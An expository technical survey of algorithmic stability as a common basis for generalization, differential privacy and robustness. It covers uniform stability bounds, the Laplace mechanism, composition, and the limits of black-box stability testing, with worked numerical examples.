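# Algorithmic Stability as a Common Basis for Privacy, Generalization and Robustness

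## What it means for an algorithm to be stable

An algorithm is stable if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. Researchers have expressed generalization, privacy and robustness as stability requirements. Generalization means that a model trained on past data should also do well on new data. Privacy means that a published statistic or model should not expose the people whose records were used to produce it. Robustness means that the output stays sound when someone has tampered with the training data or with the input to a finished model. This raises the question of whether the three requirements describe the same property or different properties with the same name.

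In *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, a graduate course at Columbia University, Geambasu argues that stability is a property common to several aims. One slide puts it at the centre of a diagram, surrounded by privacy, generalization, statistical validity, fairness and two kinds of robustness. Geambasu also cautions that differential privacy, a very strict form of stability, may be stronger than some of these aims need, and that the excess reduces accuracy. Definitions of stability differ more than the common name suggests. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) proves close links between several of them but grants that at first glance they look technically incomparable.

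### Samples, populations and neighbouring datasets

A learning algorithm takes in a dataset and returns an output, which may be a single number, such as an average, or a trained model with billions of parameters. Many algorithms also use randomness. Neural network training, for example, usually starts from random weights and goes through the records in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) describes such an algorithm as a map from inputs to probability distributions. Each dataset determines a distribution over outputs, and each run draws one output from it. A deterministic algorithm is the special case where one output has probability 1.

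The n records that the algorithm sees, z₁ to zₙ, form the sample S. Theory usually supposes that each record comes independently from one distribution D, the population. A loss function ℓ(h, z) scores model h on record z, and a higher score means a worse prediction. Three quantities follow:

- sample loss: L_S(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)]
- population loss: L_D(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h, z) for a fresh record z from D
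- generalization gap: L_D(h) − L_S(h)

If a spam filter misclassifies 2% of its training emails and 9% of new emails, the gap is 7 percentage points. A filter that memorized its training emails and guessed on all others would have a sample loss of zero, so its gap would equal its error rate on new emails.

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. This can mean either that one record replaces another and n stays fixed, or that a record is added or removed and n changes. Gaboardi, Hay and Vadhan (2024), in *Programming Frameworks for Differential Privacy*, warn that one has to choose between these conventions carefully and stick to the choice. If an algorithm sorts people by country and computes one figure per country, removing a person affects one figure, but replacing a Dane with a Chilean affects two. The algorithm is therefore half as stable under the replacement convention.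 From here on, "neighbouring" refers to replacement, the more common convention in learning theory.

### The general form

Choose a distance d_in between inputs and a distance d_out between outputs. An algorithm A is stable, for given numbers r and s, if

d_in(x, x′) ≤ r implies d_out(A(x), A(x′)) ≤ s.

An algorithm A is stable if inputs within r of each other give outputs within s of each other. When A is random, A(x) is the distribution over outputs for input x. Gaboardi and colleagues describe OpenDP, a software library that uses this general definition and lets programmers define "close" for both inputs and outputs.

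Often a single constant c works for all distances, so that d_out(A(x), A(x′)) ≤ c · d_in(x, x′). Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It makes stability easy to track through a long computation, because a step with constant b followed by a step with constant c has constant b·c overall. Suppose a first step turns each household record into at most four person records, and a second step copies each person into at most two tables. Changing one household then changes at most eight entries. *PHSafe* (2025), which describes the privacy protection for one of the 2020 US Census data releases, includes this multiplication rule among its basic tools.

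Stability alone is easy to achieve. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model is stable with s = 0, but it is useless. Being both stable and accurate is harder, and under the strictest definitions it is impossible without random bits. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) explains why in a footnote. Suppose a deterministic algorithm must return exactly the same output on any two neighbouring datasets. Replacing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, and the output stays the same at each step, so the algorithm returns the same output on every dataset. This argument does not apply to an average, because its value may change slightly at each step.

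### Four choices

To turn the general form into a definition, we have to specify what part of the input changes, which inputs the condition covers, how to compare the outputs, and whether the change is random or chosen by an adversary.

Uniform stability, the classical notion in learning theory, and differential privacy are both defined in terms of replacing one training record. But "one record" can mean several things. One customer may have hundreds of rows in a database of card payments, so hiding the effect of one row does little to protect that customer. Some systems therefore count two databases as neighbours when they differ only in one user's data. In a social network, the unit might be a single friendship, or a person and all their friendships. Other definitions allow much larger changes. Group privacy covers changes to k records, robustness to corrupted data covers changes to a fixed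 fraction of the records, and replicability covers replacing the whole sample with a new one from the same population.

Stability can also be defined for changes to the test input instead of the training data. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) points out that the definition of differential privacy works for any distance between inputs, including the norms that measure how far apart two images are. In this use, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the "database" is the image itself. The algorithm is then the trained model rather than the training procedure, and stability of one does not imply stability of the other. For example, a training procedure that always returns the same classifier is perfectly stable to changes in its training records, but that classifier's predictions may flip when a single pixel changes.

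Fairness can also be stated as a form of stability, in which people who are similar for the purpose at hand should receive similar decisions. Geambasu considers this version impractical because it needs a distance that measures how similar two people are, and a good one is hard to define.

Definitions of stability differ in which inputs they cover. Differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones no survey would produce. Replicability applies to every population, but only to typical samples from it, and it allows a small probability of failure. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with outliers and faulty measurements, usually makes the stronger assumption that most of the data come from a reasonably well-behaved population. Dwork and Lei (2008), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, ran into this difference when they tried to build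 private algorithms from robust ones. The robust methods had probabilistic guarantees for well-behaved data, but privacy has to hold in the worst case. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) adds that a private algorithm must also hide changes among ordinary records. If a method throws out every outlier and averages the rest, its output can still change noticeably when one ordinary value replaces another.

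Definitions of stability also differ in how they compare outputs. Uniform stability compares only losses, so two models with very different parameters count as close if their predictions are equally good on each test point. This is enough for generalization but too weak for privacy. Bun and colleagues mention, for example, a classifier that generalizes well while its low-order bits encode details of its training sample. Estimates of a physical quantity should be compared by the numerical distance between them. Differential privacy compares the distributions of outputs, and replicability requires identical outputs when both runs use the same random bits.

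Whether chance or an adversary changes the input is a separate question from which inputs a definition compares. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) uses a model of data corruption that involves both. First, n honest records are drawn at random from the population. An adversary may then look at the whole sample and change up to ηn of the records arbitrarily, where η is the corrupted fraction. In replicability, the only change is that a second sample is drawn at random. Uniform stability and differential privacy bound the effect of the worst possible replacement of a record, so their bounds hold whether the change is random or adversarial.

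### The mean and the median

In any dataset of 101 values between 0 and 100, replacing one value with another in that range changes the sum by at most 100, so it changes the mean by at most 100/101, or just under 1.

The median, the middle value of the sorted list, has no such guarantee. If 51 values are 0 and 50 are 100, the median is 0. If one of the zeros changes to 100, the median becomes 100, so a single record has moved it across the entire range. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) uses this case to show why the median causes problems in private data analysis. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Foundations of Data Privacy* (2015) gives the same example with salaries of zero and one million Hong Kong dollars.

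By this test the mean is stable and the median is not. Yet statisticians recommend the median because it resists bad data, and it does so in the data they usually see. Suppose the 101 values run from 45 to 55 in steps of 0.1, so the mean and median are both 50. If an adversary replaces the ten lowest values with 100, the median moves ten places up the list, to 51, but the mean rises to about 55.4, above every unaltered value.

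The mean's worst-case stability also depends on the values having a fixed range. If a typing error turns the 45 into 1,000,000, the mean moves by about 9,900 and the median by 0.1. Dwork and Lei note that a single extreme enough value can move a mean arbitrarily far.

Neither the mean nor the median can be called stable until all four choices are made. The mean is more stable if one value may change within a fixed range and the condition must hold for every dataset, but the median is more stable if an adversary may corrupt a tenth of a typical, well-concentrated sample.

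Requiring stability only on typical data can fail badly for privacy. A common way to publish a figure privately is to add random noise large enough to mask any one record. Nissim and colleagues consider scaling the noise to how far one replacement could move the median of the actual dataset. With 52 zeros and 49 hundreds, no single replacement moves the median, so there is no noise and the published answer is exactly 0. With 51 zeros and 50 hundreds, one replacement can move the median by 100, so the noise is large and the answer is almost never exactly 0. These two datasets are neighbours, but anyone who sees an answer other than 0 can rule out the first, so the amount of noise reveals the record it was supposed to hide.

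### Comparing two distributions

When outputs are random, closeness means closeness of two distributions, P and Q. Two measures of it matter most. The total variation distance is the largest difference between P(E) and Q(E) over all sets of outcomes E. The comparison behind differential privacy looks at ratios instead. For every set E it requires

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ,

and the same with P and Q exchanged. The number ε limits the ratio, and δ allows a small absolute excess.

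Suppose an algorithm answers yes with probability 0.5 on one dataset and 0.6 on a neighbouring dataset, and otherwise answers no. The total variation distance is then 0.1. Someone who sees one answer and guesses which of the two datasets produced it, when both are equally likely, will be right at most 55% of the time. The probabilities of yes differ by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and those of no by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. With δ = 0, e^ε must be at least as large as both ratios, so the condition holds when ε is at least ln 1.25, or about 0.22.

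Now let the probabilities of yes be 0 and 0.01. The total variation distance is now 0.01, a tenth of what it was before. But when δ = 0, no value of ε is large enough, because no multiple of 0 reaches 0.01. The ratio test detects a real difference here, because anyone who sees a yes, though it is rare, knows for certain which dataset it came from. The pair passes if δ is set to 0.01. When ε = 0, the condition is just that the total variation distance is at most δ.

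Two runs of an algorithm can have the same output distribution and still produce different outputs. For example, two independent tosses of a fair coin have the same distribution, with a total variation distance of 0, but they disagree half the time. This is why replicability is defined for two runs that share the same random bits.

Some definitions compare an output distribution with a fixed reference rather than with the output on a second dataset. Perfect generalization requires that, for a typical sample, the output distribution be close to one that depends only on the population. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) sorts a large family of definitions by how they measure closeness and by whether the reference may depend on the population or must be the same for all populations. Max-information compares the distribution of an output paired with the sample that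 produced it to the distribution of the same output paired with an unrelated fresh sample. If the two distributions are similar, the output reveals little about its own sample.

The table classifies these notions by the four choices. It also includes the certificate, a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a particular prediction.

| Notion | What changes | Which inputs | How outputs compare | Chance or adversary |
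|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | One training record | All datasets, all test points | Loss differs by at most β | Worst case, so both |
| Differential privacy | One record | All datasets | Distributions, by e^ε and δ | Worst case, so both |
| Group privacy | k records | All datasets | Distributions, with ε growing to kε | Worst case, so both |
| Replicability | The whole sample | Typical samples from any population | Identical output, given the same random bits | Chance |
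| Perfect generalization | The whole sample | Typical samples from any population | Distribution against a reference that depends only on the population | Chance |
| Max-information | The whole sample | Typical samples from any population | Distribution of output and own sample against output and fresh sample | Chance |
| Robustness to corrupted data | A fraction of the training records | Typical samples from a well-behaved population | Distance from the correct answer | Adversary |
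| Robustness to adversarial examples | The test input, slightly | Typical test inputs | Identical prediction | Adversary |
| Certificate | The test input, within a stated size | One given test input | Identical prediction | Adversary |

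## Uniform stability and why stable learners generalize

An algorithm A has uniform stability β if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every test record z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β.

For a randomized algorithm, ℓ here is the expected loss over its random bits. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced the definition in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). They followed work from the 1970s in which Rogers, Devroye and Wagner analysed nearest-neighbour classifiers by asking how much deleting one record matters. Bousquet and Elisseeff also delete a record instead of replacing it, so their constants double under the replacement convention.

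The size of β is meaningful only relative to the range of the loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, every algorithm satisfies the condition with β = 1. When the loss counts errors, a deterministic classifier's loss on a test record is either 0 or 1, so the smallest β for the algorithm is also 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm ignores its data. Many classifiers, however, compute a real number and report its sign. For these, Bousquet and Elisseeff use a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the number moves from zero to a margin on the correct side, so a small change in the number changes the loss only slightly.

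### The replace-one identity

Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a sample from a population, and let z′ be one more record drawn independently from the same population. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

1. The record z′ played no part in training A(S), so its expected loss equals the expected population loss: E[L_D(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′)].
2. The expected sample loss is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]. Here the test record was also a training record.
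3. Both zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from one population, so exchanging their names changes no expectation. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and zᵢ into z′, which gives E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].
4. Subtracting the expected sample loss from the expected population loss gives

E[generalization gap] = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].

Each term on the right compares two models on the record z′, one trained without it and one trained with it. The two training sets are neighbours, so each term is at most β, and so is the expected gap. The argument does not use the number of parameters in the model.

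If the memorizing spam filter guesses wrong on half of new emails, its expected loss on z′ is 0.5 when z′ was not in the training set and 0 when it was. The difference, 0.5, equals its gap. At the other extreme is an algorithm that predicts every value by the sample mean, with squared error as the loss. With 100 records from a population whose standard deviation is 10, its expected loss is 101 on a fresh record and 99 on a training record, so the gap is 2.

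Because the identity is an equality, an algorithm with a small expected gap must also be stable in this average sense. *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* proves a related equivalence for a stronger requirement, that an algorithm generalize under every parametric loss function at once.

### Two stable learners

Suppose a model is a weight vector w, and the algorithm picks the w that minimizes the sample loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖². Suppose also that the loss is convex in w (a line segment joining any two points on its graph never falls below the graph) and L-Lipschitz (moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss by at most L·d).

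The penalty makes the objective curve upward enough that moving a distance d from its minimum raises it by at least λd². Suppose the minimizers w and w′ for two neighbouring datasets are a distance d apart. Moving from w to w′ raises the first dataset's objective by at least λd², and moving back raises the second's by at least as much. But the two objectives differ in only one record, which has weight 1/n, so the two increases add up to at most 2Ld/n. Therefore d ≤ L/(λn), and the loss on any test record changes by at most L²/(λn).

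*High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) quotes a constant that gives a looser form of the bound, β ≤ 2L²/(λn). With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the looser form gives 0.002 and the derivation above gives 0.001. Either way, the model's average loss on new data should exceed its sample loss by at most a fraction of a percentage point.

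The bound grows without limit as λ shrinks towards zero, and Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that algorithms that only minimize the sample loss are not uniformly stable. A stable learner has to make some training errors that it could have avoided. Setting λ to around 1/√n gives the best attainable guarantee on expected population loss for general convex problems, and β is then also around 1/√n.

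Most modern models are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which never computes an exact minimum. It picks a training record at random, moves the weights a short way in the direction that most reduces the loss on that record, and repeats. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded its stability by comparing two runs on neighbouring datasets, with the same starting point and random choices. The step size at step t is αₜ, and the smoothness constant M limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move.

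With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an identical record. If the loss is convex and αₜ ≤ 2/M, such a step never moves the two weight vectors further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs pick the record in which the datasets differ. Each run then moves by at most αₜL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αₜL. Adding up over T steps and multiplying by L gives

β ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + … + α_T).

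With L = 1, n = 10,000 and a constant step size of 0.01, one pass through the data gives β ≤ 0.02, and ten passes give β ≤ 0.2. Shorter training therefore gives a better guarantee, though it may leave the sample loss higher. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least γ everywhere, each shared step brings the two runs closer together, so the bound is 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts.

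Without convexity, the argument fails at the steps where both runs use the same record. If the runs are on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss surface, such a step moves them down opposite slopes, away from each other. Smoothness guarantees only that one step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 + αₜM. With αₜM = 0.01, a thousand steps can multiply a small difference by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

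Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound for non-convex losses if the step sizes shrink at least as fast as c/t for a constant c. The two runs remain identical until they reach the record that differs, and the probability of reaching it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. The steps are therefore usually small by the time the runs separate. For losses between 0 and 1, β then grows no faster than T^(Mc/(Mc+1))/n, up to constants. If Mc = 1, this is √T/n, which allows many passes through the data. A constant step size meets the condition only if c grows with T, in which case the exponent approaches 1 and the bound becomes useless after about one pass.

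The same analysis gives a reason for several common practices in training neural networks. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, offsets part of the stretching. Clipping large gradients and using dropout, which ignores a random part of each gradient, both lower L.

### From the average sample to almost every sample

An analyst has only one sample, and a bound on the average over samples may not describe it. Gaps of +0.3 on half of all samples and −0.3 on the other half average to zero. Feldman and Vondrák add a practical reason to want more. People often train several versions of a model with different settings and keep the one with the lowest sample loss, so the guarantee has to hold for all the versions at once. (Even then the settings must be fixed in advance, because choosing them in the light of earlier results on the same data can void the guarantee.)

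The bound in *Stability and Generalization* treats the gap as a function of n independent records. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one record changes the population loss by at most β and the sample loss by at most β + 1/n, so it changes the gap by at most 2β + 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of independent inputs is unlikely to stray far from its mean if no single input matters much. With probability at least 1 − p, therefore,

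gap ≤ β + (2nβ + 1) · √(ln(1/p) / 2n).

For the regularized learner with n = 10,000 and β = 0.001, the expected gap is at most 0.001, but the bound that holds with 99% probability is 0.32. At β = 0.01, which is 1/√n and the level of stability that best suits general convex problems, the high-probability bound is about 3. That bound is uninformative because a gap between losses of at most 1 cannot be that large.

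Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, made the first large improvement, using a technique from differential privacy, which itself implies uniform stability. Their 2019 paper showed that requiring the bound to hold with high probability loosens it only by logarithmic factors. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and removed one of those factors. They also explain why the original bound was so loose. The generalization gap is a sum of n contributions, one for each record. Under uniform stability these contributions are only weakly correlated, so most of their fluctuations cancel, but the 2002 argument gives the same bound as if they all rose and fell together.

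Dewasurendra (2026) reports in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the last factor of ln n in August 2026. The table omits constant factors and sets p = 0.01 and β = 1/√n.

| Result | Bound on the gap | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (β√n + 1/√n) · √ln(1/p) | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | (√β + 1/√n) · √ln(1/p) | 0.24 | 0.022 |
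| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β · ln n · ln(n/p) + √(ln(1/p)/n) | 1.3 | 0.043 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | β · ln n · ln(1/p) + √(ln(1/p)/n) | 0.45 | 0.0087 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β · ln(1/p) + √(ln(1/p)/n) | 0.068 | 0.00068 |

A bound with a better rate can still be larger at a given sample size. With 10,000 records, the 2018 formula gives a smaller value than either of the 2019 formulas because their logarithms are large. The 2026 bound has a constant factor of 33 on its stability term, which is enough to make it vacuous at n = 10,000 and β = 0.01.

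Little room for improvement remains apart from constants. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that some uniformly stable algorithms have a gap of order β + 1/√n. Dewasurendra then constructed a single learner whose gap matches the 2026 bound at essentially every confidence level. The learner is artificial, and its number of features typically grows exponentially in n, but it is still uniformly stable. A sharper guarantee for a particular training method would therefore have to use an additional property, such as the curvature of its loss.

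### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks can fit randomly assigned training labels. Suppose there are ten classes and every record gets a uniformly random label. Any classifier is then right on 10% of new records on average, but a network that fits its training set has a sample error of zero, so its gap is 0.9 on average. By the replace-one identity, including a record in training lowers the error on that record by 0.9 on average.

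Uniform stability requires a single β to hold for every dataset, including randomly labelled ones. A training procedure that fits random labels therefore has a β of at least 0.9, including when it is run on correctly labelled photographs. The generalization bound is then useless for those photographs, even if the network does very well on new ones. This does not contradict the non-convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues, because a run that fits random labels must either break the theorem's conditions or have constants so large that the bound exceeds 0.9.

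Weaker definitions avoid the problem by averaging over samples from the actual population. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes two. Data-dependent uniform stability averages over the training sample but keeps the worst replacement and the worst test record. On-average stability also averages over the replacement, and tests the models trained with and without it on that replacement record. On-average stability can be large for randomly labelled images and small for correctly labelled ones, as a useful explanation of generalization requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly notes that a class of networks may be rich enough to fit arbitrary labels while training still selects predictors that are insensitive to single examples.

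The averaged definitions have drawbacks. By the identity, on-average stability equals the expected gap, so proving that it is small is the same problem as proving that the gap is small. Averaged definitions also give weaker guarantees against rare bad samples. For one of them, Bousquet and Elisseeff obtain a bound that grows as 1/√p, where p is the failure probability, while the bounds for uniform stability grow only with ln(1/p). When p is one in a million, 1/√p is 1,000 and ln(1/p) is about 14.

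Another response is to stop using the sample loss to estimate the population loss. Bousquet and colleagues argue that no useful general bound on the gap can exist for algorithms that always reach zero training error, because on some populations every model has substantial population loss. They suggest using the leave-one-out error instead, which is computed by removing each record in turn, training on the rest, and testing on the removed record. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training record, shows why this can work. It fits any labels perfectly, so its sample error is zero however badly it predicts new records. But deleting a randomly chosen record from n training records changes its prediction on a fresh record with probability at most 1/n. With 10,000 records, Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem then guarantees, with 95% probability, that the population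 error exceeds the leave-one-out error by no more than about 0.08. This guarantee also holds for random labels, where the leave-one-out error would correctly be near 90%. Bousquet and colleagues grant that comparable stability results for realistic algorithms that fit their data perfectly would take more work.

Recent theorems cover particular combinations of network and training method. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) uses uniform stability to prove generalization bounds for deep networks of finite width trained with Gauss-Newton, a method that chooses its steps using an estimate of the loss surface's curvature. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed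 power of that constant. It also reviews a form of stability that averages over the training set. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) studies a common variant of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one.

These results extend the theory well beyond convex losses, but because of the random-label argument, a bound that covers all datasets can still be informative only for training runs that would fail to fit random labels. The results also don't make β easy to find for a given network. As of October 2026, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* describes computing uniform stability as usually intractable for deep networks, because it requires a search over all neighbouring training sets and all test records.

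### Testing stability from the outside

When we can't calculate the stability of a training procedure, we may be able to measure it by retraining without one record and comparing the predictions. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied tests that can run an algorithm on any dataset but can't inspect its code. They rule out testing for uniform stability because it concerns all possible datasets. Their weaker property has a tolerance t and a rate q. An algorithm satisfies it if, when n training records and a test point are drawn from the population, dropping one training record changes the prediction by more than t with probability at most q.

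A valid test must wrongly certify an unstable algorithm with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and whatever the population. Let q* be the true rate of large changes, and let κ be roughly the number of separate datasets of size n that the available records can fill. Kim and Barber proved that the probability of certifying a stable algorithm is at most

α · ((1 − q*)/(1 − q))^κ.

Suppose α = q = 0.1 and the algorithm is perfectly stable, so q* = 0. If the tester has only n labelled records, κ is 1 and the algorithm passes with probability at most 0.11. An unstable algorithm may pass with probability 0.10, so the test barely distinguishes the two. With twenty times as much data, the limit rises to 0.82. A simple test reaches these limits. It splits the data into batches, trains on each batch with and without one record, and counts the large changes. Resampling the same records in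 more elaborate ways does not improve the test in these cases.

The proof constructs an unstable algorithm whose instability is hard to detect. Because features and responses are real numbers, there is always some value that the test has no chance of trying. The proof modifies the algorithm to return a corrupted model whenever that value appears in the training data, and modifies the population so that the value occasionally appears. This makes the algorithm unstable, but a tester with few records will probably see no difference. Inspecting the trained models or knowing that the algorithm always returns a linear model barely helps, because the flaw is in the training procedure.

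This construction needs an uncountable set of possible values, so it does not cover categorical data. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the result to data of any kind and to tests with a finite computing budget. When data are limited, a universally valid test has real power only if it can search nearly all possible values of both the features and the responses. A few class labels are easy to search, but even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels have about 10²³⁶ possibilities. The computing budget also limits power, with the number of full training runs taking the place of κ. If a developer can afford only two runs, a perfectly stable procedure passes with probability at most 0.12, however much data there is.

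These limits apply to tests that assume nothing about the algorithm. A proof can still establish stability when the code is simple enough to analyse, as with regularized regression, and Luo and Barber suggest studying cases where part of the procedure is known. An analyst who only wants to know how well a model generalizes can measure its loss on held-out records without assuming stability. The limits matter most when no records can be held out and another method assumes stability. For example, some prediction intervals are built by leaving out each record in turn, and their guarantees require a stable algorithm. For these intervals, Kim and Barber propose a weaker property that may be easier to test. It treats the dataset at hand as fixed and only the next record as random.

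## Differential privacy as a stronger form of stability

Uniform stability limits how much one training record can change a model's loss. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its output distributions on every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ pass the ratio test introduced earlier, so that for every set E of possible outputs,

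P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ.

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the pure version, with δ = 0, in 2006.

Suppose a hospital plans to publish a model trained on its patients' records, and one patient worries that an insurer will use it to refuse her cover. Let E be the set of models that would lead to a refusal. If training would produce a model in E with probability 2% when a stranger's record replaces hers, then with her own record the probability is at most 2.2% when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. At ε = 1 the limit is 5.4%. At ε = 8 there is effectively no limit, because the 2% is multiplied by e⁸, which is about 3,000. The patient doesn't need to foresee how anyone will use the model, since the inequality covers every set E. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2015) point out in *Learning with Differential Privacy* that the guarantee also holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing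 power.

A meaningful guarantee also needs a δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) discusses an algorithm called Name and Shame, which picks one record at random and publishes it in full. Replacing a record makes a difference only if the algorithm picks that record, which happens with probability 1/n. Name and Shame therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it publishes someone's record on every run.

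### The Laplace mechanism

The simplest private algorithm computes a number and adds random noise to it. Let q(S) be the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 100. Replacing one value moves the mean by at most 0.1, which is its sensitivity, Δ. The Laplace mechanism publishes q(S) plus noise with density

(1/2b) · e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε.

To see why this is private, compare the density of any published value y under two neighbouring datasets S and S′. The ratio of the density under S to that under S′ is e raised to the power (|y − q(S′)| − |y − q(S)|)/b. Since q(S) and q(S′) are at most Δ apart, the two distances differ by at most Δ, so the ratio is at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε. This bound holds at every y, so it also holds for the probabilities of every set of values, with δ = 0.

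For ε = 0.1, b is 1, and the noise lies between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. With 100,000 values instead of 1,000, that range shrinks to ±0.03. If the values have a standard deviation of 20, the mean of 1,000 of them has a sampling error of about 0.63, which is smaller than the noise's standard deviation of 1.4. At 100,000 values, the sampling error is 0.063 and the noise's standard deviation is only 0.014. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the sampling error only in proportion to 1/√n, so privacy adds relatively little error on large samples.

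### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Anyone who receives the noisy mean can round it, plot it or feed it into another program without weakening the privacy guarantee. This property is called closure under post-processing. It holds because each set of final results corresponds to the set of noisy means that produce it, and the definition of differential privacy already covers that set.

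Composition theorems bound the total ε when several algorithms run on the same data. The probability of a pair of answers is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Replacing a record changes each factor by at most e^ε, so the total is 2ε for two answers and kε for k answers. This holds even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives a smaller total of roughly ε√k if δ may be larger. The total is smaller because some answers are more likely under S and others under S′, so their effects partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives 100, while the full theorem, which includes a logarithmic factor, gives about 5.8 if δ may grow by 0.00001.

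Group privacy extends the guarantee to k changed records. Changing them one at a time takes k steps, and each step multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε when δ = 0, so the total factor is at most e^(kε). A family of five in a dataset with ε = 0.1 therefore has joint protection at ε = 0.5. The same bound limits what an attacker can achieve by planting k false records, though it weakens quickly as k grows. It also shows that ε can be too small. When k = n, the bound applies to any two datasets of n records, so an algorithm with ε = 1/n gives each output the same probability on all of them to within a factor of e, and can learn very little.

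### Why private algorithms generalize

Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and fix a test record z. For any threshold t, the models whose loss on z exceeds t form a set of outputs, so the definition applies to that set:

P(ℓ(A(S), z) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(ℓ(A(S′), z) > t) + δ.

Averaging the probability that the loss exceeds t over all t from 0 to 1 gives the expected loss. Doing this on both sides yields

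E[ℓ(A(S), z)] ≤ e^ε · E[ℓ(A(S′), z)] + δ.

Subtracting the expected loss under S′ from both sides shows that the expected loss under S exceeds it by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, because the loss under S′ is at most 1. The same bound holds with S and S′ exchanged, so a private algorithm has uniform stability with β = e^ε − 1 + δ, or about 0.105 when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

The expected generalization gap is also at most 0.105, by the replace-one identity. The proof works for any population and depends on the loss only through its range. Wang and colleagues call the step from privacy to stability a well-known observation that follows directly from the definition. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) credits Frank McSherry with first suggesting that privacy could guarantee statistical validity. It also proves a stronger result, the transfer theorem, which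 covers long sequences of questions.

The bound is informative only for small ε. With δ = 0, it reaches 1, the largest possible gap, at ε = 0.69. Also applying the definition to the complement of each set gives a sharper bound, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is 0.999, so this argument gives almost no guarantee of generalization, although the model may still generalize very well.

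### Stable learners that are not private

Uniform stability does not imply differential privacy. Regularized regression, for example, is uniformly stable but deterministic. If two neighbouring datasets lead to different weights w and w′, then the output w has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on the other, so no finite ε satisfies the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy unless δ is 1.

Suppose a model predicts each of 1,000 values between 0 and 100 by a single number w, chosen to minimize the average squared error plus 0.1 · w². The solution is the mean divided by 1.1, and replacing one value moves it by at most about 0.09. If the publisher releases w = 46 exactly, an attacker who knows that the first 999 values add up to 50,527 can compute the total, 46 × 1.1 × 1,000 = 50,600, and subtract to find that the last value is 73.

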